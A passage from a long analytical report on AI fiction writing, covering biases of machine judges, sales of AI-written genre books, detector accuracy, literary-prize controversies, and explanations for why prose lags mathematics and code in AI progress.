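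A preference for AI writing is more serious, since it affects any comparison between AI and human authors. Tutone and colleagues gave a machine judge the same stories that their human readers had rated, without saying who wrote them. The readers had found the AI and human stories about equally creative. The judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity and scored the AI stories higher than the human ones on all 11 qualities.

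The judge wasn't much better at telling good human stories from bad ones. Its Kendall correlation with human readers was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest was 0.31, for elaboration, which depends partly on the amount of detail, and that is easy to detect. A harness that used this judge to choose between drafts might therefore pick the most detailed one.

One explanation for the preference is that judges favor text that resembles what they would write. Tutone and colleagues measured how unpredictable each story was to the model that judged it, and found that less predictable stories got lower scores for novelty and originality. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* also mentions research that links self-preference to familiar text. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026),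 a judge model preferred stories by GPT-5 to stories by GPT-4o even though the GPT-5 stories were less predictable to it.

Using a judge from another company only partly guards against bias. GPT-4.1 ranked the 24 models in WebNovelBench almost exactly as DeepSeek-V3 had, with a Kendall correlation of 0.92. This agreement rules out a strong preference for one company's models, but both judges could still favor AI prose in general.

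Machine judges also tend to be too generous. Readers on Goodreads gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 stars. Llama 3.1-8B described its characters as "well-developed and complex" and gave them 4. NovelCritique, the same model trained on readers' reviews, gave them 3 and wrote that one seemed flat. When Yang and Jin told general-purpose models to list weaknesses as well as strengths, the models became too harsh.

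When a judge scores generously, better models have little room to score higher. In *POLARIS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored several models on 96 writing prompts and gave GPT-5.4 an average of 9.46 out of 10, Claude Opus 4.6 9.32, and itself 9.21. A future model could beat GPT-5.4 by at most 0.54 points, however much better it wrote, so progress would seem to be ending on a chart of these scores. A public ranking of short fiction replaced its 0-to-10 scores with head-to-head comparisons in April 2026, which don't have this upper limit.

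The same book can also get different scores from different runs or different judges. Yang and Jin found that the commercial models' scores for the same novel varied noticeably, even at settings meant to make their answers repeatable, so they averaged five runs. In *SAGE* (2026), GPT-5-mini and a Claude Sonnet model ranked 30 stories fairly similarly, with an ordinary correlation of 0.78, but Claude's scores were about half a point lower. A forecaster who compared GPT-5-mini's scores from one year with Claude's from the next could mistake the change of judge for a decline in the writing.

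### Training judges to reason

In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) tested whether a judge does better if it learns to think through a story before scoring it. They used stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words and adapted the 14 tests from *Art or Artifice?*, replacing each yes-or-no question with a score from 1 to 10. Three models reviewed the stories, but the researchers discarded one model because 93% of its scores were 10s. Another model merged the remaining two reviews into one, producing 263,911 combined reviews in total.

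They then trained three small models to write such reviews. One version of each model learned to write the review directly, and another learned to write out the reviewers' reasoning first. The direct versions completed almost every review, while the reasoning versions completed only 86% to 91%.

About 89% of the failures contained loops in which the model kept repeating a similar point. One model wrote the same sentence about a story's opening 703 times. The loops usually began while the model was assessing the story's pacing, which required it to list scenes one by one. With each repetition, the model gave its next words higher probability, so it became less likely to leave the loop. In a test on 200 stories, making the model's word choices more random cut the share of reviews with loops from 14.5% to 4.5%, but the scores then matched the training reviews slightly less well.

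Reasoning helped slightly when it finished. On 4,350 stories that one of the models could review with or without reasoning, reasoning raised the agreement between its scores and those in the training reviews by 0.042, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning made the judges better or worse by human standards, because no person scored any of the stories. Another model checked a sample of the training reviews and found that only 73% stuck to what was in the story. All the trained models were small, so the loops may be less of a problem in the largest reasoning models.

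### Checking facts with fixed rules

A judge's task is easier if it only has to find facts in the story, and fixed rules then decide whether the story passes. Pageshift's seven tests of first chapters work this way. The company's researchers chose this method because they believe language models cannot reliably tell good creative writing from bad.

In the contradiction checker built by Li and colleagues, a model collects passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and must quote both passages for every contradiction it reports. A person can check such a report in a few seconds, whereas checking a score of 7 for character development could mean reading the book. When they tested the checker on planted errors, 88% of its reports were correct, but it missed almost half of the errors.

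The model can still misread a passage, and some contradictions are deliberate, as when a narrator lies in chapter 3 and confesses in chapter 30. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish these from mistakes. *Finding Flawed Fictions* doesn't distinguish harmless plot holes from ones that ruin the plot. A thriller that misleads its readers on purpose could therefore score lower than a dull one that doesn't.

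Counting mistakes also raises the question of how to treat length. *ConWriter* (2026) warns that a model can look more consistent than it is by writing a much shorter story than the prompt requested. Li and colleagues dealt with this by ranking the stories for each prompt by

quality = words / (1 + errors)

A story of 10,000 words with one error scores 5,000, the same as a perfect story of 5,000 words. A second error lowers the longer story's score to 3,333. The formula prevents models from winning by stopping early, but halving the score for one error is arbitrary.

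Rules can only cover qualities that someone has found a way to define. *Spoiler Alert* points out that none of the 22 criteria in EQ-Bench's rubric directly measures narrative tension, and proposes testing whether the ending remains uncertain as the story goes on. However, a story with a random ending might also pass this test. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends developing separate measures for individual qualities of a story instead of one general score. Forecasters could then extrapolate consistency or tension separately, but they would still need readers to say how much of each makes a novel worth finishing.

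## AI-written books in shops and prize competitions

Sales figures show which whole books people buy with their own money, whereas most blind comparisons use short passages. But AI-written books are hard to find because their authors rarely identify them. Tuhin Chakrabarty, who ran the blind comparison of prompted and fine-tuned passages, looked for them with three colleagues for the paper *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*.

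### Sales of 14,419 genre books

The researchers started with self-published genre fiction released as ebooks on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped titles that had hardly sold and drew a random sample of 15,000 from the rest, about 60% of it romance. After they removed titles without usable sales data, 14,419 were left. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales through June 2026.

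They then ran every chapter through the detector Pangram, which divides a text into short windows and labels each one. A book's score is

AI score = 100 × (windows not labeled human-written / all windows)

The researchers classified a book as having substantial AI text if it scored above 25%. These books made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue, counting preorders and the first 90 days after release. Books with no AI text made up 62.9% of the titles and 71.7% of sales. The average book with substantial AI text therefore sold about 53% as many copies as the average book with none. Among the best-selling 5% of the sample, about 77 of 773 books, or 10%, had substantial AI text.

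The 25% cutoff is arbitrary, so the researchers also tried others. The last column below shows each group's share of sales divided by its share of titles.

| AI score above | Share of titles | Share of sales | Sales per title, compared with the average for all titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.9% | 16.1% | 65% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 61% |
| 40% | 16.9% | 9.4% | 56% |
| 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 53% |

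Books sell worse on average when the cutoff for AI text is higher. This may be because readers dislike AI prose, but people who generate most of a book with AI may also put less work into its cover and advertising.

These averages cover more than three years of steep growth. Books with substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023 but accounted for about 20% of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. By then they also made up 31% of new arrivals in each genre's top 25, which ranks only the sampled titles and is not Amazon's own list.

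The most successful of these books brought in $643,000 in its first year from 80,431 sales, or about $8 a copy. Each of the top 15 brought in at least $220,000. These figures are copies sold multiplied by price, before Amazon's commission, so the authors earned less. The sales data also doesn't separate purchases from loans through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, so some of the 80,431 sales may be loans that cost the reader nothing extra.

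### Volume and familiar phrases

Books with substantial AI text can gain a larger share of sales without getting better. Suppose such a book always sells 53% as many copies as any other book. If these books go from 10% to 32% of the titles on sale, their share of sales rises from about 6% to 20%.

AI makes this kind of growth easy. Of 385 authors who released more books with substantial AI text after their first, 287 published more per month than before. In an extreme case, which the researchers cite from a New York Times report, an author known as "Coral Hart" released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in a single year. Together they sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 each. The top book in the sample sold more than all of them combined. The case is good evidence that AI can help one person produce a lot of saleable romances, but much weaker evidence that any of them was good.

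The best-selling AI books also share many rare phrases with earlier fiction. The researchers looked for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example from an AI book is "cross my eyes and puff out my cheeks like a demented chipmunk". Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text and 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books with none. They covered 19.1% of the text in 200 books that had won or been finalists for major literary awards.

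This overlap doesn't show that a model copied any particular book. Among the AI books, a tenfold increase in revenue was associated with 7.6 percentage points more overlap, but the researchers found no clear relationship among the human-written books. Familiar language may help sell a romance but is unlikely to impress a Pulitzer jury, so a model could get better at commercial fiction without getting closer to writing the kind of book Marcus and Brundage are betting on.

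### Ratings and repeat authors

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used a wider sample that included non-fiction. They report that new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, an AI detector, and counted a book as AI if any of its preview was flagged as AI-written. The AI share was 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. The share was highest in travel and computing, and the sample included books that almost nobody bought, which probably explains why the share is so far above the 20% for genre fiction.

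Reimers and Waldfogel mostly measured success by the number of ratings a book had received, which closely tracks sales. AI books averaged 5.9 ratings and the others 81.9, but the AI books were newer and had had less time to collect them. The economists therefore estimated how many ratings each book would have six years after release, and compared books from the same category and month. The logarithm of this number was 0.945 lower for AI books, so the shortfall is

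1 − e<sup>−0.945</sup> = 0.61

or 61%. AI books also scored about 0.2 stars lower. Their prices should have helped them, since they cost $7.93 on average and the human books $16.53.

Both projects found that the average AI book does worse, but results from previews and full texts aren't quite comparable. Only 5% of the previews mixed human and AI text, while 17% of the full genre books contained a little AI text. If an author wrote the first chapter and generated the rest, the book would count as human-written based on its preview.

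Much of the difference in ratings comes from which authors use AI. More than 40% of the books by authors who started publishing after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. In eight smaller categories, AI books from 2023 received 89% fewer ratings than other books overall, but only 35% fewer than other books by the same author.

The gap between the same author's AI and non-AI books shrank between 2023 and 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this to better technology. Practice doesn't seem to explain it, because the number of AI books an author had already published made no clear difference. This is useful evidence of progress because it reflects how ordinary readers respond to whole books. However, authors may use AI mainly for their least ambitious projects, which would make AI look worse than it is.

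Progress was harder to see among the most popular books. In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most-rated new books each month were no more popular than expected from the growth elsewhere, although lower-ranked books were. The AI books that entered the top 25 in genre fiction don't necessarily contradict this, because an AI book can replace a human book that would have sold equally well, adding AI books to the bestseller list without improving it.

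The two teams disagree about the effect on human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books remained about as numerous and popular as before, but in the genre sample, revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight genres even for books with no AI text. Both findings could be right because the samples and measures differ.

### How often the detector is wrong

All these figures depend on Pangram. In the company's own tests, version 3.3, which was used on the genre books, wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts. The 566,745 test texts came from 15 fields, so these are not error rates for books.

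A book gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. If it checks n windows and wrongly flags each with probability 0.0004, independently of the others, then

P(at least one false flag) = 1 − 0.9996<sup>n</sup>

A human novel with 300 windows has an 11% chance of at least one false flag. Some books in the "light AI text" group, which needed only one flagged window, could therefore be entirely human. A 300-window human novel would need more than 75 false flags to score above 25%, which is practically impossible if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a person whose style resembles a model's could trigger the detector on every page.

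The best check of Pangram's accuracy on real books is a by-product of Reimers and Waldfogel's work. Their sample included 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a language model to write one, and Pangram detected AI writing in almost none of them. Its later results are also consistent with the growth in releases from 100,000 a month in 2022 to 300,000. If all the additional books were AI-written, the AI share would be 67%, close to the share Pangram found.

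The market statistics are probably sound. Even if the detector wrongly put 1% of the other genre books into the substantial group, which is 25 times the company's error rate, only about 120 of the 2,880 books in that group would be mistakes. Those mistakes would hardly change the averages, but they would seriously harm the authors affected.

It is harder to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, because nobody has a list of secretly AI-written novels. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned passages in Chakrabarty's earlier experiment, though that was an older test on short extracts. An author who fine-tuned a model on good novels might still appear in the group with no AI text, so the true share of AI books could be higher than reported.

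No detector can measure how much of the planning a person did. Someone who planned every scene and had a model write the prose could get the same score as someone who gave the model a one-sentence prompt. If a model invented the whole plot and a person wrote the prose, the score could be zero. The researchers may also have counted human prose that AI had edited, because they included every window of text that Pangram didn't label human-written.

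### Books that publishers accepted and then dropped

Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl* is the best-known case of a publisher acting on such evidence. Newser's *Horror Novel Canceled After Allegations That It Was AI-Generated* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Hachette canceled the American edition, planned for May 19, one day after the Times approached it with evidence. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* adds that the Times had used several detectors and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three.

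Hachette had been selling the book in Britain for about four months by then. If the detector's estimate of 78% is right, a major publisher had accepted a novel that was mostly AI text. Ballard's explanation, that a hired editor used AI, would mean that a human came up with the plot and perhaps wrote an entire earlier draft. The cancellation is not evidence about the book's quality, because Hachette acted on the allegations and not on bad reviews.

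Jerry Falade's crime novel lost its deal for a similar reason. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes an email in which his agents told publishers they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". Publishers had competed for the manuscript, so reading a text may not be enough to establish who wrote it. Because the authorship is still disputed, the case shows little about what AI can do.

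The allegation against *Daggermouth* came from the research on genre books. Holloway, news editor of the Alliance of Independent Authors, calls the novel the highest-profile self-published bestseller of the past year. The paper names no books or authors, so readers can't use it to check the allegation.

### Prizes with and without AI

Unlike sales, prizes are supposed to reward good writing, but organizers decide whether entries made with AI may compete at all. Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award for short fiction allows them, and entrants had used AI for 491 of the 2,107 submissions in 2026, or 23%. Even there, the rate at which these stories win would be weak evidence of how well AI writes, because entrants use it in such different ways.

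In one of two very different cases at France's Prix Goncourt in the same season, the jury removed *C'était ça ou mourir*, by the Haitian-Quebec writer Thélyson Orélien, from contention over suspected AI use, which he denies. If the suspicion is correct, a novel containing AI text impressed the jury enough to be in contention, but the accusation alone doesn't prove this.

The prize then went to Philippe Jaenada, who had used ChatGPT in his novel to "play with" the reader, according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026). Jaenada used the chatbot as a literary device and did not hand over the writing of the book, so his win isn't evidence that AI can write a Goncourt winner. His case shows how hard a complete ban would be to apply. The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, wants to change the rules to exclude AI, Internazionale's *La letteratura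 ai tempi dell’ia* (2026) reports, and a strict enough rule might have excluded the 2026 winner.

Reviewers don't always mark a book down when they know AI was used to write it. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2026), a first-time memoirist reports that the BookLife Prize gave the book 9.5 out of 10 and Kirkus praised its humor, although both knew about the AI use. Agents and publishers lost interest when the memoirist told them about it. This is a single, self-reported case, and the stories came from the memoirist's life, so AI didn't have to invent a plot.

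The Prix Pascal (2026), a new French award for works written with AI, requires the kind of records that other prizes lack. Entrants submit an unpublished manuscript of 300,000 characters (roughly 50,000 words) and a "seed" of up to about two pages that sets out the idea, and they declare which model they used and their prompts or agents. Five jurors judge the manuscripts anonymously. The organizers publish the winner's seed if the author agrees, which would let readers compare it with the finished book, much as in the proposed contest for novels written from a one-page prompt.

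But entrants may edit the text as much as they like, and the form relies on their honesty. The timetable is also tight. Entries closed at the end of November, about when the jury was due to choose ten finalists, and the ceremony was due in early December. A 50,000-word manuscript takes three hours and 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so each juror would need about 33 hours to read the finalists alone. There was no news of a winner by December 5.

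Internazionale reports that Jacques Attali agreed to chair the jury of the Prix Pascal on the condition that the prize not go to a novel, so the result will provide little evidence about novels. The prize's manifesto also calls for books that help with the ecological, social and ethical problems facing humanity. It states that AI's ability to write a text is no longer new and "proves nothing".

### Stories that never reach a shop

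Sales and prizes leave out fiction that people generate for themselves. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 English ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. More than a third involved generating fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, so this doesn't mean that a third of users wanted stories.

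Some users asked for almost the same story repeatedly, occasionally for months. One had more than 30 similar conversations about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. Gupta and colleagues think many such people enjoy the variations, though this user may have been dissatisfied with each version. The researchers also describe a fan-fiction reader who pasted each new chapter of a long story into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one, because the human author took two weeks to write it.

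These readers may prefer an instant story with exactly what they asked for over a well-written novel about something else. Demand for AI fiction could therefore grow a lot without a single bestseller or prize. Most of this material is far shorter than a book, so its popularity is poor evidence that models can sustain a novel.

### The versions AI has reached

AI can write most of the text of a book that strangers buy. The detector flagged more than half of the windows in 2,168 books in the genre sample, and it would have to be wrong about nearly all of those books to change this conclusion. The researchers chose books by genre, not length, so some may be novellas, but very likely at least some are novels.

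Books with AI text can also make a lot of money. This is a slightly different achievement, because the top 15 books needed a score of only just over 25% to qualify, and a person may have written most of any one of them. They are also the best of thousands of attempts, not counting unpublished drafts.

A major publisher has probably accepted a mostly AI-written novel. *Shy Girl* is the strongest candidate, but judging a single book depends much more on the detector's accuracy than estimating a market average does. The author also disputes who used the AI.

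Sales figures can't show whether a system turned a premise into a good novel without further help, because shops don't record who planned the book or fixed its ending. No mainly AI-written novel is confirmed to have won a major literary prize. That would be stronger evidence of a limit on what AI can write if such novels could compete openly, but the Nebulas exclude them and the Goncourt may soon do the same. The Prix Pascal allows AI and asks entrants how they used it, but it has no human-written entries for comparison, and its president doesn't want a novel to win.

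## Whether writing improves as fast as mathematics and code

The best model solved about 5% of the problems in the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a revised version in September 2026. Two months later, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers. AI has also improved quickly at coding. METR's time horizon for software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, by the latest estimate.

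Someone who assumes that writing improves as fast as mathematics and code would expect good AI novels soon. Checking this assumption requires scoring successive models on the same writing test, with the same prompts, judges and human competitors each time.

### How much of a trend there is

Mark Lawrence's flash-fiction polls come fairly close, but there are only two of them. A human story came first in 2023 and an AI story in 2025. Each poll had four AI stories and four human ones, so if the two groups were equally good in both years, each would have an even chance of coming first, and this sequence would occur one time in four. The AI stories' higher average in 2025 makes luck a less likely explanation, but the prompt and the human authors had also changed.

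The top models on WebNovelBench already score near the maximum, so it can measure little further improvement. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the gap in ratings between an author's AI books and their other books shrank from 2023 to 2025. This trend covers whole books, but the books' authors didn't say which models they had used. The evidence supports the claim that AI writing has improved since 2023, but it doesn't establish how fast, so we can't tell whether writing lags mathematics by a little or a lot.

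Writing can also get worse from one model to the next. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that, at a developer event in January 2026, someone raised users' complaints that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said the company had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

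Companies have since said more about prose, but mostly about prose for work. According to Every, a technology newsletter that tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic promised that the model would use fewer stock phrases and follow writing instructions more closely. The testers noticed fewer signs of AI and found the model's explanations easier to follow, but it still routinely exceeded the word counts they requested. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), opens with coding, knowledge work and science.

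The section headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional documents, computer use, code and cybersecurity. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model writes more concisely by default. Concision is useful in an email, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better stories, and it could make a full-length chapter harder to get.

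### A textbook author's experience

Nathan Lambert expected AI to learn to write good non-fiction quickly. In 2024 he half thought he would look foolish publishing a non-fiction book in 2026, but he finished his textbook on training models with human feedback. He describes the experience in *I wrote an AI textbook* on Interconnects.

Lambert found the models useful for small jobs. GPT-5.5 Pro caught surprising typos throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, and Claude was a useful editor with more taste. But he considers models "genuinely horrible" at long technical writing. Although they can get a sentence right, a whole chapter has confusing wording, muddled organization and random conceptual errors. AI wrote well under 1% of his book. He estimates that it can save 10 to 20% of the effort, so a book that takes a year without AI would still take about ten months.

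Lambert concludes that writing well is "orthogonal" to most other skills, so it hardly improves when they do. Models became superhuman at coding and mathematics, yet two of the models best known for their writing, GPT-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, are fairly old. GPT-4.5 still had this reputation after GPT-5.5 came out. Reputation is weaker evidence than a measurement of writing quality, but it suggests that Altman's hope had not come true by then.

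This is one expert's experience with one book, and the subject may have put the models at a disadvantage. Lambert wrote the book partly because the web has very little on some of its methods. A chapter of introductory statistics would be a fairer test, although Lambert thinks models also struggle to present established science.

Lambert's further conclusion, that stagnant writing should alarm people who expect AI to solve grand scientific problems, has held up less well. He reasons that solving broad scientific problems naturally requires organizing knowledge first. When he published the article, Anthropic had just reported some progress by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The later full proof is hard to reconcile with his argument, unless models had also learned to organize a chapter by then. It fits better with his view that models do well wherever someone can verify the answer.

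### Answers that a program can check

Interconnects credits much of the progress in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In a common version, the size and direction of the change depend on

adjustment = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the problem

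Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times and gets four right, and each right answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes each right attempt more likely with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one less likely with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to explain how to solve the problem, and a company can repeat the process on a huge number of problems.

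Lambert thinks the faults in AI-written chapters are compounding errors. A model can write or check one sentence or equation, but it is bad at going back over the pieces and fitting them together. Long calculations and programs used to have the same problem, and training with checkable answers greatly reduced it. In the constant-error model, this training raised p, the chance that each section is sound.

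A chapter has no answer key, so a company could use a machine judge's score as the reward. This fails if the judge's scores are too high. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, the judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity. If all 16 attempts score 5, the average is also 5, so every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing.

Random mistakes do less harm. If a judge picks the better of two drafts with probability p and its mistakes are random, each comparison carries only 2p − 1 times the signal of a perfect one. To learn as much, the model needs roughly

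1 / (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>

times as many comparisons. NovelCritique ordered 64% of pairs of novels the way Goodreads readers did, which gives a factor of about 13. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with people on 73% of pairs of short stories, for a factor of about five. A company could probably afford either. A consistent bias is worse, because longer training would only reinforce it.

Another part of the usual explanation is that assistant training rewards clear answers, while fiction needs secrets and ambiguity. Pageshift started from a model without this training, but *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* describes signs that the model had some assistant habits anyway. After learning only to write books, it could still solve about half of a set of school math problems. It also put real historical figures into historical fiction that didn't need them. The researchers suspect that the original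 model's earlier training included instruction-like material.

A habit of giving clear answers can't explain Lambert's experience, because a textbook is supposed to be clear. The lack of an automatic check affects textbooks and novels alike, so it is probably the more important cause.

### The AI-Fiction Paradox

In *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (2026), Elkins looks to the nature of fiction to explain why it is hard for AI to write. The paradox is that AI companies want modern books as training data enough to take legal risks for them, but their models still struggle to write long fiction. Meta internally described using a pirated library as a "medium-high legal risk", and Anthropic agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement covering nearly half a million works. Elkins acknowledges that the companies may not have wanted the fiction in particular. About two-thirds of the titles in one large collection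 that Meta used were non-fiction.

She calls a surprise that seems inevitable in hindsight "narrative causation", and she finds it even in romances. Readers know the couple will get together but shouldn't be able to predict how. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, though Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is evasive. A human author can add such clues in a second draft, but a model that writes the book straight through has to plan them in advance.

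Models can plan ahead a little. Elkins describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model chose possible rhyme words before it began a line of verse. When the researchers replaced the chosen word, the model wrote a different line that led to the new word. But a novel requires planning much further ahead than a line of verse does.

Fiction writers also hide what matters, such as the dinner guest in chapter 2 who turns out to be the murderer. Non-fiction writers usually repeat and emphasize their important points, and most training data is non-fiction. In the tests on whole novels in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, models correctly judged 59.8% of claims that a single sentence could settle, but only 41.6% of claims that required evidence from across the book. These results are from 2024 and concern reading, so they are only indirect evidence about what current models can write.

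The argument ends with emotion, which has to rise and fall on several scales at once, from word choice to the shape of the whole book. Elkins quotes a reviewer of *Death of an Author* who noticed an "eerie placidity" even when something alarming was happening. She also cites Tian and colleagues (2024), who found that AI stories were uniformly positive and had less tension than human ones. When the researchers explicitly included features such as turning points in the writing process, performance improved by more than 40%.

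That improvement suggests at least some of the problem is fixable. Most of the obstacles Elkins describes apply to a model that writes a book in one pass, while a model in a harness can settle the ending first and then go back to plant the clues. She largely accepts this, and she doesn't expect the current limits to be permanent. Her account also doesn't easily explain why the models failed to write Lambert's textbook, which had no mystery to set up.

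### The case for neglect

The lag may instead reflect how little effort companies have put into writing. Altman admitted this about GPT-5.2. Cheap fine-tuning, without any automatic check, also won over the expert readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment. If so little effort makes so much difference, the slow progress of ordinary models is weak evidence that writing is hard.

Lambert disagrees, and expects better harnesses, prompts and training environments to help but not to multiply the models' ability. He thinks writing is hard and lacks good training data, not simply that companies have ignored it. The fine-tuning result doesn't refute him, because the experiment tested short passages, not whether fine-tuning produces a well-organized chapter.

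But one of Lambert's examples supports the view that writing has been neglected. Claude Fable 5 responds quickly to a request for a great poem about a goldfish. When he asked how it had worked, it replied that it had made a minimal plan and hadn't drafted or revised anything. Models' accounts of how they work aren't very reliable, but the speed of the response suggests that the model didn't treat the poem as a hard problem. Lambert recommends making models work much longer on a text and consult other models as judges before they answer.

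If writing improves more slowly than mathematics and code, it is hard to tell whether companies have neglected it or whether it is more difficult to improve, because companies tend to work on what they can measure. A team can easily show that it has raised a model's FrontierMath score, but it may need thousands of hours of reading to find out whether it has improved the model's novels.

### Rewards learned from readers

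Readers could supply the missing check. In the standard method, people choose between pairs of texts, and a model learns to give each text a score s that predicts their choices:

P(a reader prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s(A) − s(B))</sup>)

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance is 73%. The score then replaces the program that checks answers in mathematics.

Altman defended this general idea in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). The host, economist Tyler Cowen, guessed in October 2025 that within a year a model would write a poem as good as Pablo Neruda's median one. He expected a poem rated 8.8 out of 10 within a few years, but wasn't sure that AI would ever write a 10. Altman thought it would. He suggested that people might only need to recognize a 10, even if they couldn't write one, because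 their judgments could guide the training.

Cowen worried that graders rely on rubrics, or lists of criteria, and that a great poem may have something no rubric covers. Training on rubrics could then make very good poems more common and great ones less likely. His guess was for one year, ending in October 2026, but he didn't say who would compare the poems.

Developers have started to work on such rewards. The *'AI mode collapse' directory*, a bibliography on Gwern's website, lists a 2025 paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues on "edit-based writing rewards", and an article by Breunig (2025) on how Kimi K2 learned to write better through reinforcement learning on qualitative data. Kimi K2 is one of the two models that Lambert singles out for their reputation for good writing, which is mildly encouraging for the method. Another 2025 title, "Generating the Funniest Joke With RL (According to GPT-4.1)",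 illustrates the risk that GPT-4.1 can rate a joke highly even if people don't find it funny.

For stories, developers could start with judges that already exist, such as NovelCritique or the LitBench judges trained on 43,827 pairs of short stories. Collecting the same number of comparisons between complete novels would be expensive but possible. At six hours a book and $15 an hour, one reader per pair would cost

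43,827 × 2 × 6 × $15 ≈ $7.9 million

This cost is about half a percent of Anthropic's proposed settlement over books. The reading would take around 526,000 hours, or more than 250 people working full-time for a year. The real cost could be several times higher, because general readers often disagree and the company would need new comparisons as its model's books changed. Even so, a leading company could probably pay for it if novels were a priority.

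### What to expect by the end of 2028

The two explanations lead to different predictions on some points. Lambert expects the best textbooks to remain "heavily crafted by the human hand" for another two to five years. The other predictions in the table are inferences from each position.

| Development | If writing is hard to train | If companies have neglected it |
|---|---|---|
| New models appear without special work on prose | Mathematics and code improve, chapters stay muddled | The same |
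| A company makes long-form writing a main goal | Passages improve, whole chapters much less | Chapters improve greatly within a release or two |
| A company trains a model on readers' preferences | The model's scores rise more than blind readers' opinion of it | Scores and blind readers' opinion rise together |
| An expert writes a textbook with AI in 2028 | The expert still does most of the work | AI does most of the drafting and organizing |

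Elkins's account implies that the same model should write much better endings when a harness has it plan and revise than when it writes in one pass, and that textbooks should improve before novels do. If assistant training is the main obstacle, small models without that training should keep writing better fiction than large assistants, but not better textbooks.

The most informative evidence would come from a leading company seriously trying to train a model for long-form writing, followed by a blind test of whole chapters. Without that evidence, two more years of muddled chapters would be consistent with both explanations.
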